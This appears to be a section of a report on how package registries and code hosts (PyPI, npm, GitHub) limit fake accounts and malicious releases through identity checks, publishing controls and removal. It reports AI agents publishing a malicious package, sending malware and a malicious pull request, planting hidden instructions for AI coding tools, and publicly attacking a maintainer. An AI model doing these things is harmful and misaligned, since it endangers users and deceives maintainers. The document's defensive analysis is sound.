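### How a document check works

Online checks differ in detail, but a typical one goes like this:

1. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card, then their own face.
2. Software reads the document and compares its layout, typefaces and visible security features with those of genuine ones.
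3. The software checks the arithmetic of the coded lines at the bottom of the document. For passport number 123456789, it multiplies the digits by 7, 3 and 1 in turn and adds the results, which gives 147. The next character must then be 7.
4. The software compares the face on the document with the applicant's, often after a liveness check.
5. An employee decides the cases that the software can't settle.

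The check digits on an identity document catch misread characters, but a forger can calculate them too. A chip containing digitally signed data is much harder to forge, but not every service reads the chip.

*SoK* roughly estimates that a fake ID costs $200 in a scheme where staff inspect the card at a counter. A picture of a fake ID to upload to a website may well cost less. A thief who uses a stolen identity doesn't have to invent one, but if the service checks the user's face, the thief needs one that matches the ID photograph.

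Renting an identity avoids both problems. A real person passes the check with a genuine document and their own face, then hands over the account. No test of the document can detect this, because nothing about the document is false. People have sold accounts this way for years. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid online pieceworkers about $252 for 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. Those accounts required no document, but DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a Chinese-language wholesaler that sells TikTok accounts marked as "real-name verified", which implies that they have already passed China's national identity check.

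### What a verified account costs

The best evidence on prices comes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, it tracks the prices charged by sellers that receive verification texts on a customer's behalf, for more than 500 platforms and nearly every country. The researchers identified 17 sellers, shortlisted the ten with the most web traffic and use four at a time. Software collects each seller's prices and stock, and COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. The averages therefore reflect what is on sale, which may differ from what people buy.

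Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Meta, Grindr and Shopify were among the cheapest platforms at $0.08, while X and Instagram averaged $0.10, Amazon $0.12, Telegram $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial". The sellers also offer verifications for OpenAI, so a platform that traces an agent to a customer of the agent's model provider may find only another throwaway number.

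These prices are for a code, which doesn't always produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with numbers from one large seller and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the kind of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms have learned to recognise many of them, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

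Sellers keep physical SIM cards in racks of devices called SIM boxes. CyberScoop reports that European police seized 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 active cards in October 2025. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links the service that used them to more than 49 million accounts. That is over 1,200 accounts per active card, although the service had presumably used many other cards before then.

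If several accounts can share a phone number, a bulk buyer can pay less per account than the price of a verification code. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculated the difference from prices published for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. A mailbox and a solved CAPTCHA added about half a cent per account. At those prices, 250 accounts would cost $36.43 with a separate code for each, but between $8.43 and $22.43 with 50 shared SIM cards. A platform that assumed one code per account would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

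Limiting the number of accounts per phone number reduces the saving from reusing numbers, and a strict enough limit removes it. Making numbers more expensive works less well. If a platform's rules add $1 to the price of an acceptable number, an honest newcomer pays the whole dollar for one account, while someone who puts five accounts on each number pays 20 cents per account. A limit also has drawbacks. The platform must keep a record of the numbers to count the accounts on each, and people who share a phone may have to share the allowance.

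### A flood of accounts and a single release

Suppose a spammer wants 250 accounts to fill a registry with advertisements, and another attacker wants one account to publish a malicious package. PyPI has no phone check, so the table shows prices from other services, under the assumption that accounts don't share a number, card or document.

| What the attacker buys | One account | 250 accounts |
|---|---|---|
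| Text code at the average price for Meta | $0.08 | $20 |
| Text code at the average American price | $0.26 | $65 |
| Text code at the average price for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $255 |
| Text code at the average Japanese price | $4.93 | $1,232.50 |
| Fake payment card, lowest estimate | $25 | $6,250 |
| Fake ID | $200 | $50,000 |

Failed attempts raise the cost if the seller charges for them. If each attempt costs *p* and a proportion *s* of attempts succeed, *n* accounts cost about *np*/*s*. At the American price and a success rate of 21%, the flood costs about $310 instead of $65, and the single account costs $1.24 instead of 26 cents.

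Whether these sums deter anyone depends on what the attack earns. Suppose each attacker expects to make $500. The spammer loses money once an account costs more than $2, so even a phone check at Japanese prices would stop the spammer. The other attacker can pay up to $500 for one account and would still profit after buying a $200 fake ID. To deter that attacker by price alone, the registry would need a check so expensive that few volunteers would accept it.

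Removing accounts quickly makes the check more effective. If the registry closes nine accounts before the tenth succeeds, the attacker has to buy ten identities, which cost $2,000 at $200 each.

An agent without money may be no more able to buy an eight-cent verification code than a $200 document. The agent in the PyPI test, for example, never obtained a phone number. A phone check could therefore stop some agents that decide to register by themselves, provided the platform refuses free disposable numbers. It would not stop an agent that finds card details during its task and is willing to use them.

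A fee also doesn't stop an agent whose operator pays it. But if the operator is honest and merely careless, the payment leaves a trail to a person who can switch the agent off. Shambaugh had no such trail after MJ Rathbun's attack. A criminal operator would use a card that leads to somebody else.

### South Korea's real-name law

From July 2007, a South Korean law required websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify the identity of anyone who posted. According to Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 in 2009. The number of websites covered rose from 37 to 153. Users proved their identity with their resident registration number, a national identification number, but could still post under a pseudonym. The law's supporters hoped to reduce libel, false rumours and abuse.

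The law had some effect on a popular political forum that Cho and Kim studied in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. The proportion of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after it, whereas it had risen in the same period of the previous year. The proportion barely changed on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names.

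Other results were less encouraging. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) cites a study by the communications regulator in which malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percentage points in a year, from 13.9% of forum posts in 2007. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when many sites had stopped verifying commenters. On sites that still did, 18.1% of comments were abusive, against 11.5% on the others. The sites chose for themselves whether to verify, so the comparison doesn't prove that verification encouraged abuse, but it doesn't support the law either.

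People who commented through a social media account were abusive 10.7% of the time, compared with 17% for those who didn't. They may have cared more about what acquaintances could see than about a number in a website's database. But they had also chosen to use that account, so they may have been less abusive to begin with.

Real names may work better for other purposes. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found that the quality of information on a Chinese investment platform improved after it began verifying names, compared with a rival that began at a different time. None of these studies measured malicious software.

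South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down on August 23, 2012. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that the judges found no proof that the law had reduced libel or false information. In passages translated in Open Net Korea's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), the court also objected that offenders could use another person's name and number, that foreigners without a number couldn't post at all, and that many users had moved to foreign sites. It added that storing everyone's identity "treats all people as potential criminals".

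In 2011, before the ruling, hackers stole the stored details of 35 million users of the social network Cyworld, more than half the country's population. The law had thus helped create a supply of stolen identities that people could use to evade it. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013), most websites could no longer collect the numbers after the ruling, but mobile phone companies still did.

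### The case for identity checks at a registry

A package registry has a stronger reason to ask for legal names than a discussion forum, because a single release can run on many machines before anyone reads it. If the registry holds the publisher's legal name, police can start with a person instead of a disposable email address. Some people who would publish malware under a throwaway name won't do it under their own. The registry can also ban the person, who would then need someone else's identity to return. If it sells services to publishers, it may need their names anyway to avoid dealing with people under economic sanctions.

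Clean Up The Internet's *New report on fraud, fake accounts, and the User Verification Duty* (2023) makes a similar argument about social media in Britain, where more than 80% of fraud takes place online and most of it relies on deception about identity. The argument is weaker for a registry, because a fraudster usually needs the victim to believe a false identity, while a malicious package can work even if nobody looks at who published it.

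Google's identity checks on Android developers will be the largest trial of such checks among software publishers. Google has begun blocking apps from unregistered developers in some countries, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will apply wherever a user gets an app, but that experienced users will still be able to install unregistered ones. It is too early to know whether the rule reduces malware.

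Critics say the rule gives Google the power to shut out any developer in the world. LineageOS, which makes a version of Android without Google's software, took a more measured view, saying that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers may also be convenient for Google (quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification*). A nonprofit running a public registry would have less to gain from that power, but the registry's users would still depend on it to use the power fairly.

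Knowing the name behind an account helps least when an attacker has hijacked it. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes two such attacks on npm. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used maintainers' stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages. In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Those releases carried valid provenance, a signed record of where a package came from. In both cases, a registry that looked up the publisher's legal name would have identified a victim rather than the attacker. *ToolFlood* notes that the incidents don't show how common such hijackings are.

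### The case against them

Volunteers write much of the software on public registries, and some of them use pseudonyms. A developer with a pseudonym can still be accountable. After six years of publishing under one name, the developer has a record that other people can judge and a reputation to lose if the registry closes the account. A new account has no such record, even if it shows a legal name.

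A developer may want to keep the names separate because of an employer who dislikes outside work, a former partner who is looking for them, or a government that objects to software for avoiding censorship. The South Korean court valued anonymity because it lets people criticise majority opinion without giving in to pressure, and take part in debate regardless of class, age or sex. *Censorship Chokepoints* warns that people who fear identification may censor themselves. Their fear can be reasonable. A pseudonymous blogger in South Korea was arrested and tried for posts about the economy, though he was acquitted.

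Supporters of identity checks can suggest that the registry keep legal names private and display only pseudonyms, but this would protect developers only from other users, not from a government that can demand the records. South Korea's law allowed this arrangement. Open Net Korea says investigators there obtained the stored identities of people who had posted on several million web pages a year, without a warrant and without telling them.

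A document check would also exclude the hundreds of millions of people who have no official document. Others have a document that the checking service doesn't recognise, or have changed their name since it was issued. A registry would have to handle these exceptions by hand. If 500 people a day applied to publish and the software couldn't decide 5% of the applications, someone would have to review 25 cases a day. At fifteen minutes each, that would take more than six hours. A large company can hire someone to do this, but volunteers would have to give up time they now spend on malware reports.

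Identity documents collected by platforms can become a target for attackers. In September 2025, the chat service Discord discovered that an intruder had got into its customer service system. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says the intruder may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which an outside company had been using to review appeals about users' ages. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the attackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs, but they were trying to extort money from Discord and had a reason to exaggerate. The affected users had cooperated by providing identification, and they can't change their faces or dates of birth as they could a leaked password.

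### Checking fewer people

A registry could limit these costs by checking only some publishers. Paid and organisation accounts are an obvious place to start, because their owners already provide billing details and often want users to know the account is genuine. The registry would have to confirm that the applicant may act for the organisation. Twitter failed to do this when it sold a blue check mark to an account impersonating Eli Lilly. These checks would protect companies from impersonation, but an attacker could avoid them by opening a free personal account.

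Checking the identities of the owners of widely used packages would cover the releases that could do the most damage while sparing most volunteers. But it would have missed the new package in the PyPI test, and it wouldn't prevent attacks like Shai-Hulud. Some pseudonymous maintainers might quit rather than comply, leaving a popular package with nobody to repair it. The registry could instead accept a statement from a software foundation that knows the maintainer. It should also commit to a threshold in advance, since South Korea's fell to a third of its original level within two years.

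A third option is to ask for a document only after something suspicious happens. If the detector in the earlier example triggered the requests, and agents made up 1% of sign-ups, two-thirds of the requests would go to people flagged by mistake. Evidence of harm would be a better trigger. Even then, an attacker can abandon a suspected account and buy another, while an honest developer must hand over a passport or lose years of work.

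Complaints are a particularly risky trigger for identity checks. Caragliano describes how hostile governments used Facebook's real-name rule against activists by reporting their pseudonymous accounts. In November 2010, Facebook removed an Egyptian page with more than 400,000 followers because its administrator used a pseudonym. The removal came on the day of an election that the page was going to be used to monitor. Facebook restored the page after someone in the United States agreed to act as administrator.

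Even a rarely used check can build up a large store of documents, as Discord's age appeals did. A registry can delete the images once it has a result, but if it deletes the name too, it can no longer help investigators find the publisher. It could leave the name with an outside verifier and keep only a reference number, which a court could order the verifier to match to the name. The registry would then have no identities to leak, but the verifier might hold those of users from many platforms, which would make it a more valuable target than any single platform.

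## Limiting what a new account can publish

Malicious code does the same damage to the computer that installs it whether an AI agent, a person with a forged passport or a thief with a maintainer's password released it. Publishing controls therefore let a registry limit what an account may release, how it may do so, or how soon others can install the release, without working out who is human. If a control delays an honest developer by mistake, the registry hasn't accused the developer of being a bot or asked for a passport. Honest agents can also comply with most of these controls.

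However, registries built many of these controls to protect established projects from thieves, so the controls check that a release comes from the account's owner. An agent that opens its own account passes this check because it is the owner.

A registry also cannot have someone read every release. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's only full-time safety engineer, told a 2026 conference that people create 8,000 to 24,000 new projects on PyPI each month, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. If each project's first release took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 44 to 133 hours a day.

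### Proving that a release comes from the owner

A second login factor stops a thief who has only the password. But someone who types a code from an authentication app into a convincing copy of the PyPI site gives it to the attacker, who can use it at once. Security keys and passkeys avoid this by responding only to the real site's address. Four PyPI users fell for a phishing campaign in 2025, and PyPI found that the attacker had used the access to upload two releases of a project called num2words. PyPI now also asks people who log in with codes to confirm by email. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of its active users had a factor that resists phishing, according to PyPI's review of the year.

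An upload token is easier to exploit, because anyone who copies it can publish without the second factor. Developers often store tokens in the automated systems that build their software. In another 2025 campaign, attackers changed the build instructions of many GitHub projects to send PyPI tokens to an outside server. PyPI cancelled the stolen tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them on PyPI.

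Trusted publishing removes the stored token. It gives the right to release a project to a known build system, such as GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated tasks on GitHub's machines:

1. The project's owner tells the registry once which repository, and which set of build instructions in it, may publish the project.
2. At release time, the build system runs those instructions and issues a signed statement of which repository and instructions are running.
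3. The registry checks the signature and compares the statement with what the owner entered.
4. If they match, the registry returns a token that works only for that project and soon expires.
5. The build system uploads the release with that token.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. More than 50,000 PyPI projects now use it, and it accounted for just over 20% of the files uploaded in 2025. That share has grown while total uploads rose from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025, by PyPI's count. Trusted publishing also helps outsiders notice a theft. GitHub's *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub* explains that people investigate when a project that has always used it suddenly publishes with an ordinary token.

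A signed attestation is a record of where a file came from, published beside the file. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped PyPI build the feature, presents this provenance as an improvement on older signatures, which PyPI had dropped. According to Sigstore, the project behind the signing technology, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations without extra work. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation.

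Attestations have been most useful after an attack. When attackers compromised the Ultralytics project, responders could audit what had happened because the project used both trusted publishing and attestations, as Martin-Jones recounts in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. The malicious release still reached PyPI. An attestation shows which process built a file, so it is still valid if attackers control that process, as they did at TanStack in May 2026.

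Trusted publishing also makes projects depend on a few build providers. When PyPI introduced attestations, a developer complained in the discussion thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that even the manual route required GitHub Actions, which was little use to people who hosted their code elsewhere. PyPI has since begun accepting GitLab servers that projects run themselves and letting organisations use their own identity servers, and npm added the build service CircleCI in April 2026. But a volunteer who builds releases on a home computer would have to find a provider if a registry made trusted publishing compulsory.

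Shared build tools can also spread a compromise. Attackers got into two popular Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, through the way both projects used Trivy, a security scanner, in their builds. They referred to Trivy by a label that could later point to different code. GitHub advises developers to refer to one exact version instead.

None of this does much to limit a new account. An agent that has joined PyPI can open a repository on a code host, name its own build instructions as the trusted publisher and produce genuine attestations for malware. Needing a second account would slow the agent down, and investigators would know from the attestations which repository to examine.

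### Shai-Hulud and npm's response

The Shai-Hulud attacks of 2025 show what these controls are for. Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, and it moved through npm roughly like this:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and npm ran a script that came with it. Packages may legitimately use such scripts to finish setting themselves up.
2. The script searched the developer's computer for credentials, including npm tokens.
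3. With those credentials, the worm published infected versions of the developer's own packages.
4. Other developers installed these, and the cycle started again.

GitHub, which owns npm, learned of the worm on September 14. It removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The worm did not spread to PyPI, but the exposed credentials included some PyPI tokens, which PyPI cancelled.

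GitHub then announced that npm would allow only three ways of publishing: from a developer's own machine with a second factor, with a token that lasts at most seven days, or through trusted publishing. It also planned to gradually replace codes from authentication apps with security keys and passkeys. A seven-day token is much safer than one that never expires, but the limit mainly protects against thieves who store tokens for later, because a worm can use a stolen token within minutes.

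GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* lists the changes that followed in 2026, which interrupt the cycle at other points. Version 12 of npm no longer runs install scripts by default, so users have to approve the ones that some popular packages need. If someone changes the email address on an account that controls important packages, or logs in with a recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours to give the real owner time to object.

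npm also introduced staged publishing in May. The build system uploads a finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it yet. A maintainer then reviews and approves it with a second factor, and npm releases it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends configuring trusted publishing so that the build system can only add to the queue. A worm that steals the build system's credentials then can't release anything by itself. The protection is optional, so it does nothing for maintainers who don't turn it on. PyPI plans something similar, called staged previews, as part of a new upload system that its developers haven't yet standardised.

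The npm manual, in Debian's *npm-stage*, calls this approval "proof-of-presence" and defines it as a human taking part and authenticating. That description is fair when a thief has the token and the maintainer has the security key, but not when an agent opened the account, because the agent set up the second factor and can approve its own package. Replacing authentication apps with passkeys wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because some passkeys are software too.

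GitHub's list includes no figures for attacks prevented, and the TanStack attack came eight months after the first announcement. Several of the changes were made after that attack, so it can't show whether they work.

### PyPI's 14-day rule

A release on PyPI is a set of files, often one for each operating system or version of Python. Until July 2026, a project's owner could add a file to a release of any age. Many companies install only a fixed version, such as 2.1, because a release that has been harmless for two years seems safe. But an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to version 2.1, and an installer might have chosen it as the best match for the user's computer.

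PyPI now rejects new files once a release is more than 14 days old. Its announcement, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), says no attacker is known to have added files to an old release, and suggests that attackers hadn't noticed they could. The proposal dates from January 2024 but stalled because some projects relied on adding files later to support new versions of Python. The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks revived it.

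Before acting, PyPI's developers measured how many projects the rule would affect, which is unusual among these controls. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 projects had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* gives figures for all projects, covering releases made since the start of 2025. Of these projects, 1,295 had added a file after 14 days or more, 1,611 after seven days and 2,478 after one. A one-day limit would have affected almost twice as many projects as a 14-day limit. Projects affected by the rule can still release software by publishing a new version, though this takes some work.

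The rule broke a workflow its designers had overlooked. One maintainer rehearsed the release process every night on TestPyPI, a practice copy of the registry, and complained in the same discussion that the rehearsals now failed unless each used a new version number. A supporter argued that PyPI could drop the rule later but could not undo an attack. That is a good argument for a precaution that causes little disruption, but it would justify almost any rule if nobody had measured the disruption.

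The 14-day rule would have made no difference to the agent in Anthropic's test, which published a new package.

### Making new releases wait

Delaying a new account's publications works even if the owner is dishonest. A registry could, for example, hold everything a new account publishes for 24 hours while automatic scanners examine it. PyPI gets several hundred new projects a day, so people could review only those the scanners flagged.

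The hold would have to cover more than the first release, since an attacker can publish something harmless, wait for it to clear and then upload the malicious version. It might cover every release in the account's first month. A newcomer who fixes a broken first version would then wait another day for the fix to go out, which is annoying but bearable. Waiting may not deter an agent, so the delay is useful only if somebody examines the code in the meantime.

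Even a low scanner error rate affects many people on a large registry. GitHub scans every version of the more than 30,000 packages that developers publish on npm each day, and finds hundreds with malicious code. A human confirms each detection before GitHub acts, because wrongly flagging 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. Holding a package for a few hours does much less harm than removing it, so weaker evidence could reasonably justify a hold.

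Quarantine is a similar measure for a package that is already public. The registry makes the project unavailable while an administrator investigates, and can restore it if the suspicion was wrong. Since 2025, PyPI has also published each project's status in a form that installers can read, so they can warn users when a project is quarantined.

Some attacks depend on the name more than on the account. PyPI now flags new projects whose names look like misspellings of existing ones. That check would probably have missed the package in Anthropic's test, which took an unregistered name from a company's setup instructions. A company can prevent this attack by registering the names it uses internally first. On npm, it can also publish under a prefix that only its members may use. But if every company reserves hundreds of names, few good ones will remain for people with software to share. In 2025,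 PyPI already handled more than 500 requests for names that somebody else held.

People who install software can also wait before using a new version. Since July 2026, Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the packages a project uses, has ignored new versions until they are three days old. The PyPI incident suggests that malware would still be discovered if ordinary users waited, because the systems that installed the package apparently all belonged to security vendors looking for malware, who have no reason to wait. These vendors could still miss malware that stays inactive for a week or runs only on one company's machines.

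A waiting period also delays repairs. Dependabot proposes security updates without waiting, but a tool can exempt only releases identified as repairs. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, users stay exposed for three more days. Dependabot's wait also doesn't apply when a developer installs a package by hand. The fictional company in Anthropic's test told its staff to do that, so it would have needed a waiting period in the installer.

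### Holds, caps and vouching on code hosts

Many projects on code hosts run automatic checks on every pull request, and these checks may execute a newcomer's code before anyone has read it. In 2021, after people had abused this, GitHub began holding the checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until someone with write access to the project approves them. Forgejo, free software for running a code host, has a similar hold. A project's maintainers can approve a contributor once or permanently. After a one-time approval, the next change to the pull request needs approval again, so a contributor can't get clean code approved and then have the checks run different code.

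The hold worked in AISI's incident. WorkOS reports that the checks on the agent's pull request stayed in the queue, unapproved. Stopping the attack also depended on a user who warned the maintainer that the code would download malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the user as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas.

A first-time hold does not stop someone who has stolen an account that the project already trusts. In July 2026 GitHub therefore began to hold any malicious-looking automated run in a public repository. Someone with write access must approve the run in a logged-in browser session, so a thief who has only a token can't approve it.

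Maintainers can also restrict who may send them work. Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access. In June it added the same restriction for issues, the threads where users report problems. A milder option limits how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, including those opened by the outsider's AI agent.

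GitHub introduced the cap because writing code has become much faster than reviewing it. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by 2026. It also quotes maintainers of the software projects Homebrew and AutoGPT praising the cap, but GitHub chose these testimonials and gives no figures for the cap's effect.

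A per-project cap doesn't limit an account that contributes to many projects. An agent called Kai Gritun joined GitHub on February 1, 2026, and within two weeks opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, an average of barely more than one each. Several projects accepted its code without knowing an AI agent had written it, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. GitHub acknowledges the gap and is exploring limits that would apply across projects.

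Kai Gritun's contributions were apparently sound, so a rule that accepted good code from anyone would have accepted them. They also show how quickly an agent can build a record. GitHub is considering whether to lift the cap automatically for people with an older account or an earlier merged pull request in the project. An agent could meet either condition given a little time, and an attacker could then use the record that an honest-looking agent had built.

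Vouching relies on people's judgement of a contributor instead. Mitchell Hashimoto's *Vouch*, an experimental tool that the terminal program Ghostty uses, keeps a list of people whom a project's collaborators have vouched for or denounced. It can automatically close a pull request from anyone who isn't on the list. Two fake reviewers couldn't have vouched for each other in such a project, because only collaborators can add names. Projects can also read one another's lists, so a known contributor doesn't have to start again at each one. However, an agent that deceives one careless project may also gain entry to the projects that read its list.

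Most of these restrictions burden newcomers. A student who has found a bug may know nobody who could vouch for them, and a project that accepts code only from collaborators may never learn that the student's fix was good. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says this is why its controls are optional. A small project with one tired volunteer may still be right to use them.

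### The 2026 incidents, control by control

The table compares what each control would have done to the agents' own accounts with what it does when someone steals an established one.

| Control | Malicious package on PyPI | Malicious pull request on GitHub | Stolen account or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | No effect, since the agent set it up | No effect | Stops many password thefts, but not a stolen upload token |
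| Trusted publishing | Might have slowed the agent, if compulsory | Not relevant | Leaves no stored token to steal |
| Attestation | A trail to the agent's repository | Not relevant | Helps investigators |
| Staged release | No effect, since the agent could approve | Not relevant | Stops a thief without the second factor |
| 14-day rule | No effect | Not relevant | Protects old releases |
| Reserved name | Would have blocked this package | Not relevant | No effect |
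| Hold on new accounts' releases | Would have kept the package from the public | Not relevant | No effect on an old account |
| Waiting period in the installer | Would have protected the intended target | Relevant only after a release | Works if someone finds the malware in time |
| Hold on a newcomer's automated checks | Not relevant | Kept the code off the build machines | No effect if the project trusts the account |
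| Pull requests from collaborators or vouched users only | Not relevant | Would have blocked the pull request | No effect if the owner has access |

A hold at PyPI would have done little to prevent the one serious breach that followed. The credentials leaked from a security company's scanner, and scanners would still need to install a package during the hold to examine it. In July Anthropic said it believed this scanner had treated PyPI packages as safe to install. The security company could have prevented the leak by keeping credentials off the machine that runs unknown code.

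Limiting pull requests to collaborators on GitHub would have blocked only one of the agent's routes. The agent also sent the project's two developers five emails, some of which carried malware, and hid instructions for AI coding tools in another of the maintainer's repositories. The fake reviewer could still have commented, because anyone can comment on a pull request even when only collaborators can open one. A maintainer could also have barred outsiders from commenting, but that would have blocked the student who spotted the malware.

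Limits on pull requests also don't stop an account from publishing in other ways. Matplotlib could already refuse MJ Rathbun's code without a new control, but no limit on contributions would have stopped the agent from attacking Shambaugh on its own website.

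## Removing packages and accounts after the fact

When a harmful release gets past a registry's publishing controls, the registry has to take it down. Outsiders often notice it first. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan its packages, and since 2024 it has also given users a way to report a project as malware. Reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically. An administrator then decides whether to delete the project and disable the account. If an attacker published the release with a maintainer's stolen tokens, the maintainer keeps the account but has to replace the tokens.

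The 2026 thefts that hit LiteLLM and Telnyx show how long removal takes for popular packages. By PyPI's count, the malicious LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the project. Telnyx took 3 hours and 42 minutes, although its quarantine was automatic. In both cases, about half the delay came after the first report, so faster scanning could have shortened only the half before it.

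Taking a package down doesn't clean the computers that have already installed it. According to one entry in OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, any such computer should be considered fully compromised, and its owner should replace every password and key stored on it. Deleting the package may leave other malware behind.

Copies also survive on mirrors, which are servers that many organisations run to duplicate a registry's files. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on mirrors around the world. For 72% of the malicious packages it examined, downloads continued long after someone had discovered the malware. Developers sometimes bundle one package inside another, so malicious code can also stay in use under a different name.

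### The inbox.ru flood

In June 2025 someone began opening PyPI accounts in bulk with addresses at inbox.ru, a Russian email service. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* reconstructs what happened:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | First account opened, with a verified address, a second login factor and an upload token |
| June 11 | 46 more accounts in three hours |
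| June 24 | 207 more accounts in four hours |
| June 26 to July 2 | 1,497 new projects, 740 of them on June 30 |
| July 8 | A user alerts PyPI |
| July 10 and 11 | 28 more projects |

On the busiest day, 740 of the projects appeared, about as many as PyPI normally gained in a day in early 2026. Yet PyPI learned of them only when a user wrote in, twelve days after the first appeared. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, had recommended that the user install a project that didn't exist. Attackers can register names that models tend to invent and wait for people to follow the models' advice, a trick called slopsquatting.

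The projects contained no code, which probably explains why malware scanners didn't flag them. PyPI thought the campaign might have been a rehearsal for a later attack. It removed the projects and disabled the accounts.

The registrations were easier to spot than the projects. On June 24, a new inbox.ru account appeared about every 70 seconds for four hours. An alert for sudden bursts of registrations from one email domain might have caught the accounts two days before they published anything, without PyPI having to determine what kind of software was creating them.

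### From banning email domains to checking addresses

PyPI also barred new registrations from inbox.ru addresses, as it had done earlier with two domains run by Microsoft, a much larger email provider. In June 2024, a campaign of more than 160 projects in one day used outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses. PyPI said attackers used or paid for bot farms that could get past Outlook's defences against automated sign-ups, so it banned both domains from new accounts. The ban also shut out honest newcomers who had no other address.

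The ban lasted 28 months, until PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) announced on October 16 that PyPI was accepting both domains again. Until then, PyPI had relied on two lists of forbidden domains, one public and one its own. Such lists can block a domain that offers only throwaway addresses, but they can't distinguish a throwaway outlook.com address from a real one.

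PyPI still checks each email address against its lists first. If the address passes, PyPI uses an outside service, UserCheck, to determine whether it is disposable. When UserCheck identifies a whole domain as a disposable provider, PyPI automatically adds the domain to its list. Staff and volunteers used to investigate such domains by hand, which delayed the response.

In roughly its first month, the check led PyPI to block 62 disposable domains and more than 120 attempts to use a throwaway address at an otherwise acceptable provider. PyPI reported that the overwhelming majority of addresses passed, so the check rejects far fewer people than a ban on all of Outlook would. The figures don't show how many rejected addresses belonged to honest people or how many bad addresses passed.

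The check might have hindered the agent in the 2026 PyPI test, which registered through a disposable email service missing from PyPI's lists. It seems less useful against the campaign that led to the Outlook ban. A mailbox that a bot farm opens at Outlook and keeps for months isn't disposable in the usual sense, so the service may well approve it. PyPI also now depends on a donated service, which presumably receives the addresses of people trying to join. That is a smaller loss of privacy than having to give a phone number, but newcomers may not expect it.

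### Closing registration for a few hours

When removals can't keep up with new accounts, a registry can stop accepting new users. PyPI did this for about 30 hours starting on May 20, 2023. Its administrators wrote that the volume of malicious users and projects had "outpaced our ability to respond", especially with several of them on leave (The Hacker News, 2023). The Python Software Foundation's director of infrastructure later said the suspension was simply a matter of staffing.

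*PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks*, by the security firm Phylum, describes a malware seller on GitHub whose programs secretly fetched a password stealer from PyPI. Each time PyPI removed the stealer, a script opened a new account and uploaded it again under a random name, usually within an hour. When PyPI suspended new account registration, the script stopped working, and the seller moved the stealer to a fixed web address outside PyPI.

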